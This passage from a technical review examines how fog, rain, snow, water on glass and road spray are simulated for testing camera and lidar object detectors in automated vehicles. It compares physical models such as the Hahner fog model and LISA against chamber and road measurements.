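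The same missing brightness makes glare too weak. Fog, wet glass and the lens spread some of a lamp's light over the surrounding pixels, which can hide a pedestrian beside an oncoming car. If a program spreads only the light of the stored white pixel, the glare from this lamp is a hundred times too faint and the pedestrian remains visible. Glare can also merge two headlamps into one, so a car looks like a motorcycle.

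To simulate lamps accurately, a tester needs either recordings that don't clip at white or a simulated scene in which every lamp has a physical brightness, as in SynFog.

### Drops, film and wipers

Water on the glass can cause failures even when the road is dry. For *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the American motoring organization AAA drove four production cars while a nozzle sprayed water over the windscreen. With automatic emergency braking on, the cars hit a stationary dummy vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. With lane keeping on, they crossed a lane marking in 69% of runs. According to AAA's *Rained Out*, the water never reached the road surface or the tyres, and the cars gave no warning.

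These percentages don't correspond to a known rainfall. Li, Pao and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Investigation of ADAS Camera Performance Degradation Using a Realistic Rain Simulation* that spray nozzles produce drops of unrealistic sizes. They built a wind-tunnel system to reproduce the drop sizes that a moving car encounters.

How much a drop hides depends on its distance from the lens. For example, if a camera with an opening 3 mm wide and a focal length of 1,000 pixels sits 5 cm behind a 2 mm drop on the windscreen, the drop is far out of focus and blurs into a patch about 100 pixels wide. It can block at most 44% of the light from any distant object, because the rest passes beside it. The object keeps over half its contrast, so drawing the drop with a sharp edge and hiding everything behind it makes the effect much too severe.

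One drop can cover the whole opening of an exposed lens, and *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that this can easily disable a camera. According to *M2GAN* (2021), objects seen through out-of-focus drops look larger, rounder and heavily blurred. A detector may therefore report the wrong size or class, or miss the object.

*Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* computes how raindrops bend light. Its program places drops on a virtual glass plate in front of a Cityscapes photograph, traces rays through them and applies a disc-shaped blur to imitate drops that are out of focus. Because the rays end on a flat picture, a simulated drop can't show a lamp or a patch of sky outside the frame, as a real drop would.

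Testers can compare such drops with real ones. *Raindrops on Windshield* (2021) provides 8,190 images, 3,390 of them with drops and masks marking their locations. Researchers have also photographed the same scene through two identical glass plates, one sprayed and one dry. The dry plate keeps the image from shifting between the two pictures. *Clear Roads, Clear Vision* (2025) lists 1,119 such pairs, taken with the glass 2 to 5 cm from the lens.

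Agreement between two sets of images with simulated drops is weaker evidence than agreement with images of real drops. *Worsening Perception* (2021) added drops to real photographs and to simulator images. Detection fell at the same rate in both, though it was about 8 percentage points lower on the simulator images throughout. This shows that the added drops affect detection similarly in both kinds of image, but the comparison included no real drops.

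A film of water on the lens makes lane markings look wavy where its thickness varies. Fine condensation obscures near and far objects equally, so a uniform blend is a reasonable first model of misted glass, even though it fails for fog.

Wipers remove the water but interrupt the view. In *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022), an AAA engineer says that a passing blade can make the car lose track of the lane markings. A blade moving at 1 m/s crosses a 10 cm patch of glass in a tenth of a second. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames per second records three frames, and a car at 72 km/h travels 2 m. A realistic sequence would block those frames, clear most of the drops and let new ones build up until the next sweep. Worn blades also leave streaks, which spread the light from lamps.

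### Computing where the water goes

The amount of water that reaches a lens depends on the car's speed, the airflow around it and the direction the camera faces, as well as the rainfall rate. In rain of 10 mm per hour, a forward-facing lens of one square centimetre on a car at 72 km/h would meet about six drops a second, including one wider than 1 mm every two seconds. But the air flowing around the car deflects many of the small drops, and turbulence carries others to cameras that face sideways or backwards. Hamidi studied this in *Water Contamination of a Side View Camera Monitoring System*, using experiments and computational fluid dynamics, which calculates the airflow and the paths of the drops.

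Other researchers feed those drops into an optical model. In Ansys' *Simulation Lets Autonomous Vehicles See Their Way Clear of Bad Weather* (2021), one program computes the rain and the water that vehicles throw up, and exports each drop's position and size. A second traces light through the drops to the camera and produces a picture for the detector. In Ansys' example, the detector's confidence in a car on the left fell from 0.87 in clear weather to 0.47 in light rain. In moderate rain, its confidence in that car and in a pedestrian fell below the threshold of 0.2, while its confidence in the car in front was still 0.87.

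This is one scene from a company that sells the software, with no comparison to real rain. Ozarkar, Gely and Zhou (2022), in *Physics-Based Simulation Solutions for Testing Performance of Sensors and Perception Algorithm*, also found that vehicle detection became much worse in moderate rain, but the detector's predictions became inconsistent when they systematically varied the rain data. A detector can therefore pass or fail on a single rendered picture by chance, even if the physics behind the picture is detailed.

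### Separating the causes

Image faults that look alike can have different causes. Becker and colleagues label each fault by its visible effect and by whether it arises in the environment, the lens and sensor, the processing or the data transfer. Blur, for example, can come from poor focus, motion during the exposure or smoothing by the processor, and a detector that works on one kind of blur may fail on another.

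Water on the lens is hard to place in this scheme. Becker and colleagues list droplets and lens obstructions under the environment, but elsewhere they assign an effect called "lens obstruction" to the lens and sensor. They describe such assignments as conventions. Weather testers would do better with a separate category for the glass, because a wiper or heater can clear the glass but not fog in the air. The severity levels of "lens obstruction" also need care, because levels 3, 4 and 5 are almost the same by all three of their image measures.

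Video helps tell the causes apart. Drops on the glass stay at nearly the same pixels while the scene moves behind them, rain in the air changes position in every frame, and sensor noise changes at random from pixel to pixel.

### What a tester can leave out

To decide whether a part of the camera model matters, a tester can run the detector with and without it, as Xie and colleagues did with noise. If the score changes no more than it does between two random sets of noise or drops, the tester can leave the part out, at least for that detector and those scenes. This shows only whether the part affects the detector, so the tester still needs to check the part against the real camera.

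Overlays on real photographs can often safely omit lens errors because the photographs already contain them, but simulator images lack them. Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, added the blur of a simple two-element lens to two simulated fisheye pictures and measured how sharpness varied between the centre and the edge. Their lens calculation agreed closely with an industrial optics program, but they did not check it against a physical lens.

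Some testers use a real camera instead of modelling one. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* describes a test in which cameras captured a simulated environment and the share of missed objects rose by up to 40% at night or in fog. The camera's noise and processing are real in such a test, but if the camera films an ordinary screen, the headlamps are far too dim.

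| Part of the model | Failure it can reveal | When a tester can leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Blending in linear light | Missing low-contrast objects in fog | Only if the recording is already linear |
| Sensor noise | Missing small or distant objects | Bright scenes in which the objects keep most of their contrast |
| Automatic exposure | Losing objects in white, dark or blurred frames | Single images whose exposure suits the simulated weather |
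| True lamp brightness | Missing people in glare, or merging two lamps | Daytime scenes without important lamps |
| Lens blur and dimming | Missing objects near the edge of the frame | Real photographs from the same camera |
| Water on the glass | Wrong size or class, or lost lane markings | Dry, sheltered cameras, or tests of fog in the air alone |
| Wipers | Losing track of lanes for a few frames | Cameras outside the wiped area, or single images |

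## Simulating fog, rain and snow in lidar data

A lidar usually keeps only one or two echoes from each laser pulse. A program that adds weather to a recording made in clear conditions therefore has to determine, for every point, whether the lidar would still detect the object's echo, miss it, or record a stronger echo from fog, rain or snow instead.

### Random deletion and jitter

The crudest programs delete some points at random and add small random errors to the distances of the others. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) recommends both steps to imitate an imperfect sensor, but adds that realistic data also need weather effects.

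Random deletion removes about the same share of points from near and far objects. In fog with 50 m visibility, echoes from a car at 10 m keep 30% of their strength and echoes from a car at 40 m keep 0.8%, so a real lidar might record the nearer car almost completely and miss the further one. Jitter of a few centimetres also can't reproduce fog points, which may lie tens of metres in front of the object.

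Some methods improve on this without computing any echoes. Mohamed and Huang describe one that uses exponential functions to set the chance of deleting a point or moving it towards the sensor. Another, made to match measurements in a 30 m fog chamber, weakens each echo and scatters false points evenly over distance. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) call the even scattering a gross oversimplification in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, because nearby droplets return far more light than distant ones. They also found that the fog-chamber model adds the amplifier's gain to the signal instead of multiplying the signal by it, so an object that returns no light can still count as detected.

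### Two echoes from one pulse

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, calculate the power that reaches the sensor as the sum of two echoes. The first is the hard-target return, from a solid object at distance R₀. Its peak is

P_hard = C · P₀ · β₀ · exp(−2αR₀) / R₀²

where P₀ is the peak power of the pulse, C is a constant of the sensor and β₀ describes how strongly the object reflects. The exponential is the round-trip loss in the fog, and R₀² accounts for the spreading of the reflected light.

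The second echo is the soft-target return. Fog fills the beam, so it sends back a little light from every distance up to the object. The backscatter coefficient β gives the strength of this reflection per metre of fog (it is not the β that many camera papers use for extinction). A laser pulse has a length, so light from several metres of fog arrives at the same moment and adds up:

P_soft(R) = C · P₀ · β · ∫ sin²(πt/2τ) · ξ(r) · exp(−2αr)/r² dt, with r = R − ct/2

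The integral runs over the duration of the pulse, from t = 0 to 2τ, and includes only fog in front of the object. The sin² term describes the rise and fall of the pulse, and τ is its width at half power. The factor ξ(r) is the share of the beam within the receiver's field of view. The laser and receiver sit side by side, so ξ is 0 at the sensor and reaches 1 within about 2 m. Without ξ, the 1/r² term would make the fog's simulated brightness grow without limit close to the sensor.

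In fog with 50 m visibility, α is 0.06 per metre, so a camera receives exp(−2.4), or 9%, of the light from an object 40 m away. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo from the same object falls to exp(−4.8), or 0.8%, of its strength in clear air. Without fog, the object would return an echo this weak from about 440 m.

### Adding fog point by point

The program of Hahner and colleagues takes each point of a clear recording, with its distance R₀ and its intensity i (the recorded strength of the echo), and works through five steps:

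1. Weaken the original echo to i · exp(−2αR₀).
2. Work out the strength of the pulse from the clear echo, as C · P₀ = i · R₀²/β₀.
3. Compute the fog's echo every 10 cm between the sensor and the object, and note its highest value and the distance where that occurs.
4. If the object's echo is stronger, leave the point where it is and store the weaker intensity.
5. If the fog's echo is stronger, move the point along its beam to the distance of the fog's peak, multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2, and store the fog's intensity.

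The random factor keeps the false points from forming a perfect circle around the sensor. Finally, the program stretches all intensities to the full 0–255 range, because the real sensor adjusts its own gain.

The published algorithm sets no minimum echo strength, so it never drops a point. It either keeps each point or turns it into a fog point. A real lidar returns no point when the echoes from both the object and the fog are too weak.

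The program also can't add points to beams that returned nothing in clear weather, such as those aimed at the sky. But real fog produces the most false points in open views. Hahner and colleagues show a real scene where false points appear on the open side of the road but not on the side with a hill.

The third consequence is that a black car and a white van disappear behind the fog at the same distance, because the intensity i appears in both echoes and cancels when the program compares them. In reality the fog's echo doesn't depend on what stands behind it, so the black car would disappear first. A tester can correct this by using one fixed pulse strength for all points and calculating a separate β₀ for each point from its echo in clear weather. This works only if the lidar doesn't vary its laser power from pulse to pulse, as some lidars do.

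### Which parameters need calibrating

| Parameter | Value in the fog study | Where a tester gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction α | 3/visibility | Chosen visibility |
| Backscatter β | 0.046/visibility | Approximation; depends on droplet size |
| Pulse width τ | 20 ns | Manufacturer or measurement |
| Object reflection β₀ | 10⁻⁶/π for every point | Fitting to real foggy recordings from the same sensor |
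| Overlap ξ | Complete within 2 m | Positions of laser and receiver |

The value of β₀ matters most. In theory, it is Γ/π for a matt surface, where Γ is the share of light the surface reflects. Hahner and colleagues instead set Γ to one millionth because this gave intensities like those in real fog. This value also compensates for an error in the printed formulas, which omit a factor of 2/c from the object's echo but keep it in the fog's. A tester who enters a measured reflectivity without restoring that factor would get almost no false points at any distance.

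With the published constants and an overlap that is complete from 1 m, the fog's echo becomes stronger than the object's at about 36 m in fog of 50 m visibility. FogDrive's simulated lidar goes nearly blind at the same distance. Making β₀ ten times smaller or larger moves this limit to about 23 m or 49 m, so a wrong β₀ can determine whether a car at 30 m is visible in a test. Halving the pulse width to 10 ns, the value the same group used in its later work on snow, moves the limit by only about a metre, but it moves the false points from roughly 4.5 m to 3 m.

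### Results in real fog

To test the model, Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors on 3,469 clear lidar scenes from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset of real drives in bad weather. They added simulated fog to about five-sixths of the training scenes, choosing the visibility at random from 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m. Then they tested the detectors on 786 real scenes in dense fog, 946 in light fog and 1,847 in clear weather.

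They compared this with three alternatives: training on clear data alone, training on the older fog-chamber model, and a filter. The filter exploits a lidar that reports both the strongest and the last echo of each pulse, and keeps only points that appear in both. The average precision for cars of medium difficulty in real dense fog, in per cent, was:

| Detector | Clear data only | Clear data with filter | Older fog model | New fog model |
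|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 35.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |

Training with the new model gave every detector its best score, with an average gain of 2.8 points over training on clear data. The older model, with less careful physics, gave a gain of 1.9 points, about two-thirds as much. Both gains are small compared with the loss in dense fog. PV-RCNN scored 77.1 in clear weather and 31 points lower in dense fog, and training with the new model recovered less than 5% of that difference.

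The results for other conditions and road users were mixed. In light fog, three detectors improved and two got slightly worse, while clear-weather scores stayed within a point of their old values. Pedestrian detection scores in dense fog rose for three detectors and fell by about a point for PV-RCNN and Part-A². The dense-fog scenes contain only 28 cyclists, too few to say much about cyclist detection.

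As with rendered rain, gains from training on simulated fog don't show whether the fog works as a test. To find out, one would train a detector only on clear-weather data and compare its scores in simulated and real fog of the same visibility.

### The size of the droplets

Under the formula β = 0.046/visibility, two fogs with the same visibility reflect equally. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* instead calculates β from the droplet sizes using Mie theory, the exact solution for light scattering by a sphere. For a dense fog with 20 droplets per cubic centimetre, most commonly 10 µm in radius, this method gives a β of 0.0202, about 18 times the 0.0011 from the formula.

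Much of that difference may come from a difference in convention. Mie programs commonly report backscatter as if the droplet scattered equally in all directions, which makes the number 4π (about 12.6) times larger than the one used in the lidar equation. Dividing by 4π gives 0.0016, only about one and a half times the formula's value. The study also uses a visibility of 40 m in the formula for β, although its α of 0.029 implies 103 m.

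The researchers then trained and tested the detector PV-RCNN++ on each kind of simulated fog. In dense fog, its mAP was 1.3 to 2.7 points higher with the visibility formula than with the droplet calculation, and they concluded that the formula overstates how well detection works. The formula raised all the scores for cyclists and pedestrians but slightly lowered those for cars of medium and hard difficulty. The losses of about 8% and 10% mentioned in the paper's conclusion are differences between easy and hard objects, not errors of the formula.

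In moderate fog, the choice of droplet size distribution mattered more than the shortcut. Using a second distribution lowered the mAP by 1.4 to 3.0 points compared with the first. The experiment included no real fog, so we can't tell which version is closest to what a lidar would record.

### Measurements in a fog chamber

Testers can check these models against measurements from a fog chamber. For *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) placed four lidars, two from Velodyne and two from Ibeo, in a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand that keeps fog at a chosen visibility. A person holding a panel with 90% reflectivity walked away from the sensors until the lidars no longer detected it. At visibilities below 40 m, every lidar lost the panel well before it was 25 m away. The panels got wet and partly mirror-like, so dry ones might disappear even sooner.

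With the published constants of Hahner and colleagues, an object's echo at 40 m visibility stays stronger than the fog's out to about 30 m, which is too far. The LISA program of Kilic and colleagues comes closer to the real limit because it applies the missing threshold, discarding any echo weaker than that of a 90% reflective object at the lidar's maximum range in clear air. For a maximum range of 120 m, the limit in the same fog is 22 m for the white panel and 14 m for an object that reflects 10%. But LISA's fog version produces no false points. A tester can combine the two methods by running the five steps above and then deleting every point whose echo falls below LISA's threshold.

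The chamber can also produce two kinds of fog, with average droplet diameters of 2 µm and 6 µm (*Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). Bijelic and colleagues found that when visibility was about 13 m, all four lidars performed worse in the fog with smaller droplets than in the other fog, but at higher visibilities they performed equally well or better in it. A single correction for droplet size would therefore not fit all fog densities.

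Raising the sensor's laser power extended its range in fog but overloaded the detector in clear air and light fog. In the equations, extra power strengthens the echoes from the fog and the object by the same factor. It therefore helps only when the object's echo is too weak to register, not when the fog's echo is stronger than the object's.

Changing a lidar's wavelength has limited benefit in fog. Bijelic and colleagues cite laboratory measurements in which fog with less than 500 m visibility removed about the same share of light at all wavelengths from 600 to 1,500 nm. Some lidars use 1,550 nm instead of the usual 905 nm. Eye-safety rules allow stronger pulses at 1,550 nm, but the lasers and detectors cost more. A tester who simulates such a lidar should change the pulse power and the noise but leave α almost unchanged.

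### More than one echo

Many lidars report two or three echoes per pulse, and the object's echo may be among them even when the fog's is stronger. In the chamber, the last echoes matched the clear scene better than the strongest ones, although the white panel disappeared at nearly the same distance in both. A program that simulates such a sensor should store both the object's echo and the fog's if both are above the threshold.

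How often extra echoes help depends on the fog. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, recorded the complete signal of every pulse before the lidar reduced it to points. They blew artificial fog between the sensor and parked vehicles 10–20 m away, and sorted the recordings by how much of the vehicles' echo survived:

| Share of the echo that survived | Object is the strongest echo | Among the two strongest | Among the three strongest |
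|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | – | 79.7% | 87.1% |
| 40–70% | 26.4% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Below 40% | 11.6% | 25.5% | 34.9% |

These losses are far greater than the fog model would predict. In uniform fog with a visibility of about 100 m, an object at 15 m keeps 40% of its echo. With the published constants, an object's echo in that fog would be stronger than the fog's own echo out to about 60 m, so the model would keep every one of these vehicles. The comparison is inexact because the fog was patchy and the sensor was of a different type, but constants fitted to one lidar clearly can't be assumed to suit another.

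Ikeda and colleagues give two reasons such models fall short. The models use the same fog for every beam, whereas real fog may cover only half of a car. The models also leave out how the detector counts light. The sensor in this experiment counts single photons with many small elements. If λ photons arrive at N elements, each element fires with probability 1 − exp(−λ/N). Doubling the light from two to four photons per element raises this only from 86% to 98%, so strong echoes all look alike. An element that has just fired on nearby fog also can't fire again for a short time, so it may miss the light from the car.

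### Rain

Kilic and colleagues calculate the α of rain from the drop sizes and check it against a formula that predicts measured values to within 25%:

α = 1.45 · R^0.64 decibels per kilometre

where R is the rainfall in mm per hour. Dividing by 4.34 converts decibels to the unit that the exponential needs. At 10 mm per hour, this gives nearly the same small α as the camera models, and an object at 50 m keeps 86% of its echo.

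Individual large drops disturb the measurement more, so LISA places them at random along each beam. Because the beam widens with distance, most of the drops in it are far away, where they reflect little. A drop's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the share of the beam that the drop covers and the share of its reflected light that reaches the sensor both fall with the square of distance. In a beam that widens by 3 mm per metre, a 2 mm drop at 2 m covers a ninth of the beam and reflects about 2% of the light that hits it. Its echo is still ten times as strong as that of a dark car at 40 m, so the lidar records the drop. At 10 m the drop's echo would be 625 times weaker, and the lidar would record the car.

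For each point, LISA compares the object's echo with that of the strongest drop. It keeps the stronger one, or deletes the point if both are below the threshold. The remaining points get a random distance error, which grows as the echo weakens. An echo with 1% of its original strength has ten times the error. To save time, the program leaves out the combined echo of several drops close together.

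*DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) simulates blocking differently. It sends several rays through each beam, checks which rays hit randomly placed drops, and deletes a point if drops block its beam.

Kilic and colleagues retrained detectors on Waymo recordings with weather simulated by LISA. They report higher mAP on real rainy scenes, with a larger gain than from earlier models. Those models were the crude ones described at the start of this section, so they were not hard to outperform.

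### Snow and wet roads

*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) treats snowflakes as opaque spheres and calculates which part of each beam they block. It weakens only the beams that hit a flake, whereas LISA weakens every echo according to its distance. It also adds up echoes that overlap in time, so several flakes close together can produce a stronger echo than a car even when each flake's own echo is weaker.

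The calculation places snowflakes in a two-dimensional slice for each of the lidar's scan lines, so a 5 mm flake blocks a sixth of a beam 30 mm wide. In three dimensions, a sphere of that diameter would cover only 1/36 of the beam's cross-sectional area.

A second program simulates a wet road. Water reflects much of a laser beam forwards, away from the sensor, and the researchers identify wet roads as the main cause of missing road points in their data. They calculate the reflection from a water film 0.1 to 1.2 mm deep and delete every road point whose echo falls below the sensor's noise level.

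They then trained seven detectors, adding snow to every tenth training scene, and tested them on 1,404 real scenes in heavy snow. Each score for cars is the average of three training runs:

| Detector | Clear data only | Fog model | LISA | Snow | Snow and wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 39.7 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| VoxelRCNN-Car | 39.5 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| CenterPoint | 38.7 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
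| Part-A² | 36.6 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 37.5 |
| PointRCNN | 36.7 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| SECOND | 36.1 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| PointPillars | 30.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 32.9 | 31.4 |

Training on simulated snow improved every detector, by 1.4 points on average. Adding simulated wet roads reduced the average gain to 1.2 points. The gains were smaller in light snow, where SECOND did worse after training with simulated snow and wet roads than with clear-weather data.

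LISA also follows the physics of light and particles, but it noticeably improved only one of the seven detectors and made five worse. The fog model had helped all five detectors in fog, but it was also of little use in snow. A physics-based model can therefore fail both in the weather it simulates and in other weather.

### Recent comparisons with measured data

Some newer programs learn the effect of weather from recordings instead of calculating it. *WeatherGen* (2025) compares one of these programs and popular physics-based simulations with real lidar data from dense fog, heavy snow and rain. The learned program's data matched the real data significantly better. A likely reason, according to *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is that physics-based models simplify how varied weather interacts with the sensor. That paper's method combines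 physics with learning. But a learned program can also reproduce the characteristics of the sensor that made the recordings, and a tester can't set its α or correct its β₀ for a different lidar.

Machine learning may help most with the intensity of echoes, which depends on materials that a simulator has no data on. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* trains a network on real Waymo data to predict intensity from colour, distance and type of object. Adding the weather as an input reduced the network's average error by only 3–4%. In heavy rain, the error fell slightly in one of two set-ups and rose slightly in the other.

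Large generative models now produce lidar data from a written description. In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), changing only the weather sentence in the description of one highway scene reduced the share of beams that returned a point from 59% to 43% in rain and 48% in fog. Rain removed points from the nearby road, as the wet-road model predicts, and fog removed points beyond 50 m. The pattern is plausible, but the size of these losses can't be checked because, as with DeepRoad's images, the weather has no stated visibility or rainfall rate.

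The data from Ikeda and colleagues would allow a stricter check. They recorded 7,527 real foggy frames and simulated another 12,000 in the same format, modelling patchy fog, repeated scattering and the photon-counting sensor. They have not yet reported how detectors trained on the simulated frames perform on the real ones, and in the real frames the fog is artificial and the vehicles are all nearby.

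## Simulating spray behind other vehicles

Spray trails behind individual vehicles and moves with the traffic, whereas rain falls across the whole scene. Spray needs only a wet road, so it can be thick after the rain has stopped. Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, estimate that North America and Europe have roads wet enough for spray about 100 times a year, dense fog 12 times and heavy rain five times. The density of spray depends on the speed and shape of the vehicle ahead and the depth of water on the road, so raising the rainfall rate in a rain model does not produce it.

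### How tyres throw up water

A tyre moves water in four ways, which *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* takes from research of the 1970s. It pushes a bow wave ahead of it, throws a side wave outwards, carries a thin film on its surface, and lifts water in its tread grooves and flings it off behind. The underbody and mudflaps catch most of the bow wave and the film. For the water from the grooves, the volume per second is

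Q = K · b · v · h

where b is the width of the tyre, K the share of that width taken up by grooves, v the speed and h the depth of water in the grooves. For a tyre 20 cm wide with a quarter of its width in grooves, 1 mm of water at 100 km/h gives 1.4 litres per second. In drops 1 mm wide, that is over 2.6 million drops per second from one tyre. Once the water is deeper than the grooves, the excess goes into the side wave.

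By this formula, a car at 50 km/h throws up half as much water as at 100 km/h. The amount of light the plume blocks changes by more than that, because faster tyres also produce smaller drops, and a litre of water blocks twice as much light in 0.5 mm drops as in 1 mm drops. *Simulating Road Spray Effects in Automotive Lidar Sensor Models* (Linnhoff, Scheuble and colleagues, 2022) reports track tests in which plumes only began to appear at about 50 km/h.

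### Clusters that look like vehicles

Linnhoff and colleagues drove a small car and a large van over a watered airfield at 50 to 130 km/h and recorded the spray with lidar. Turbulence gathers the drops into clumps, and a clustering algorithm assigned over 84% of the spray points in one scan to such clusters. A detector trained on clear-weather data sometimes reported several neighbouring clusters as a vehicle.

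*Data Augmentation of Automotive LIDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Situations* (Vargas Rivero, Gerbich and colleagues, 2021) shows a real spray plume whose points form almost the same "L" as the rear and side of a car. Such false objects can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily. The sensor in that study recorded similar intensities for spray and for the vehicle in front, so only the shape distinguished them. In the recordings of Linnhoff and colleagues, however, about 96% of spray points had an intensity of 0 or 1 on a scale up to 255. A filter that deletes low-intensity points might therefore work with one lidar and fail with another.

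Deleting spray points is also risky because some may belong to a solid object, such as cargo that has fallen off a lorry. Vargas Rivero and colleagues added simulated boxes, 20 cm to 2 m in size, to real motorway recordings of spray and trained a small network to pick out the boxes' points. Its F-score, which combines missed and false detections, was 92 out of 100. The test boxes were also simulated, so the score may not hold for real debris.

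### The spray-machine benchmark

Real spray is hard to repeat because the water on a road drains away and varies from place to place. Walz and colleagues instead attached nozzles to the rear doors and boot lid of a car and fed them from a 100-litre tank. A second car carried a camera behind the windscreen, a radar in the grille and two roof lidars. The HDL64-S3D lidar spins its whole housing, which throws off water, while the VLP32C spins inside a fixed cover.

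In the moving tests, the spray car overtook and cut in front. When it was 10 km/h faster, an observer judged the camera picture too poor to steer by for three to four seconds, even with the wipers running. When it was 20 km/h faster, this lasted about one second. The spray tail visible in the lidar data grew from 13.5 m at 60 km/h to 22 m at 100 km/h. With the spinning housing, the detector found the car in every distance band, but at some distances it also reported a false object in every scan.

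In the stationary tests, the spray car stood 10 m ahead. With the wipers on, the camera detector's average precision was 71% by day and 29% at night, compared with 100% at both times in clear conditions. At night, it fell to 4% when the brake lights were on, because the water scattered their light. Without wipers, it was close to zero in every case.

The lidar results below count a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%:

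| Condition | Spinning housing: points | Spinning housing: precision | Fixed cover: points | Fixed cover: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4,993 | 100% | 2,015 | 100% |
| Coarse spray | 5,219 | 77% | 1,001 | 78% |
| Fine spray | 5,480 | 25% | 128 | 16% |

With the spinning housing, fine spray increased the number of points by 10% and badly distorted the position and size of the boxes. A thin film of water on the fixed cover removed nearly all the points. Walz and colleagues report a loss of 96%, but the averages in the table give 94%.

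The radar tracked the spray car throughout. Walz and colleagues judged this by inspection and did not measure the radar's performance, so the test supports using radar to confirm a vehicle ahead but doesn't show that spray leaves radar data unchanged. The stationary results are better for comparing sensors than for predicting performance on a road, because a parked car has no turbulent wake and the researchers raised the water pressure to compensate.

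### The film on the cover

The plume and the film need separate models. A plume affects only the beams that cross it and adds false points, while a film weakens every beam that passes through the wet part of the cover. If the film transmits a fraction T of the light each way, each echo through it falls to T² of its dry strength. By the lidar power equation, the echo from a large surface weakens with the square of distance, so the maximum range falls to T times its dry value. The VLP32C has a nominal range of 200 m but recorded nothing beyond 28 m when wet. A film that transmits 14% of the light each way would explain this.

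The film also reduced the number of false objects, because the lidar could no longer detect the plume. A tester who counts only false objects could therefore rate a lidar that detects almost nothing above one that works properly.

Vargas Rivero (2024), in *Simulation of LIDAR sensors in real environmental conditions*, divides the light's path into the sensor cover, the atmosphere and material thrown up by other objects, and models each separately. For the cover, he collects samples of dirt and other deposits, measures their optical properties and stores them as textures that change each simulated beam. The result depends on the cover's shape and material, so a texture from one sensor may not suit another.

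Drop size matters here too. The fixed-cover lidar lost only half its points in coarse spray, possibly because heavy drops run off while fine ones stay. Cleaning systems also change the film. Shah, Pattankar and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Methodology for Simulating Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Cleaning*, simulated water jets on a lidar cover and found that cleaning became considerably less effective above a certain vehicle speed.

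In a recording, the beams that point away from the plume help separate the effect of the spray from that of water on the sensor cover. If those beams also lose points, the cover is probably wet, although a wet road can also cause points on the ground to go missing.

### Ways to simulate the plume

The program in *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* emits drops from the rear wheels of each simulated vehicle. The drops move under gravity and wind, starting with some sideways speed, and a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 varies the amount of water to imitate an uneven road. The spray's intensity comes from real Waymo recordings. The program assumes that drops become invisible after 1.5 seconds and that every drop is 1 mm wide, although real ones range from about 0.2 to 6 mm. The paper gives the intensity a mean of 0.0025 and a variance of 0.0004, but that variance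 would make about 45% of the intensities negative, so 0.0004 is probably the standard deviation.

Vargas Rivero and colleagues also emit particles from the wheels, but each particle stands for one lidar point instead of one drop, so 8 to 50 particles per wheel in each frame are enough. They tuned the forces on the particles to real measurements, and the spatial distribution of the simulated points correlated with the real one at 0.5 to 0.74. Linnhoff and colleagues object that this comparison adds up points over many scans, which hides the clumps in each scan. A simulated plume that is too smooth could score well on this measure without ever causing a false detection of a car.

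Their own program simulates the clusters directly:

1. Remove some of the road points, using the wet-road model of Hahner and colleagues.
2. Place new spherical clusters at random behind each moving vehicle. Their number depends on speed, vehicle type and water depth, and half of them have a radius below about 30 cm.
3. Give each cluster the speed of the vehicle, then slow it down.
4. Cast the lidar's beams through the clusters. A beam that hits a typical fresh cluster has about a 10% chance of returning a point, and this chance falls as the cluster ages.
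5. Weaken the beams that pass through, and keep the strongest echo of each.

In still air, the third step changes a cluster's speed v over a time step Δt to

v − 0.15 · v² · Δt

With the lidar's step of 0.1 seconds, a cluster released at 100 km/h slows to 58 km/h after one step and 27 km/h after five. In those five steps, it moves 5.4 m in the van's direction, while the van travels 13.9 m. The constant 0.15 is valid only for this step length and must be refitted for a lidar with a different scan rate.

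Linnhoff and colleagues measured the number, size, movement and lifetime of the clusters. They assumed that clusters are spheres spread evenly behind the vehicle, and that plumes from different vehicles don't interact. They could not map the water depth, so an operator sorted the road into three levels of wetness, and the model assigns these levels depths of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 mm.

Inside a cluster, the fitted extinction coefficient is 0.02 per metre, the same as in fog with 150 m visibility. Linnhoff and colleagues compare this with rain of 3 mm per hour, based on measurements with another lidar, but the rain formula that Kilic and colleagues used for LISA gives this coefficient only at about 600 mm per hour. A pulse that crosses 10 m of clusters in both directions still keeps 67% of its strength.

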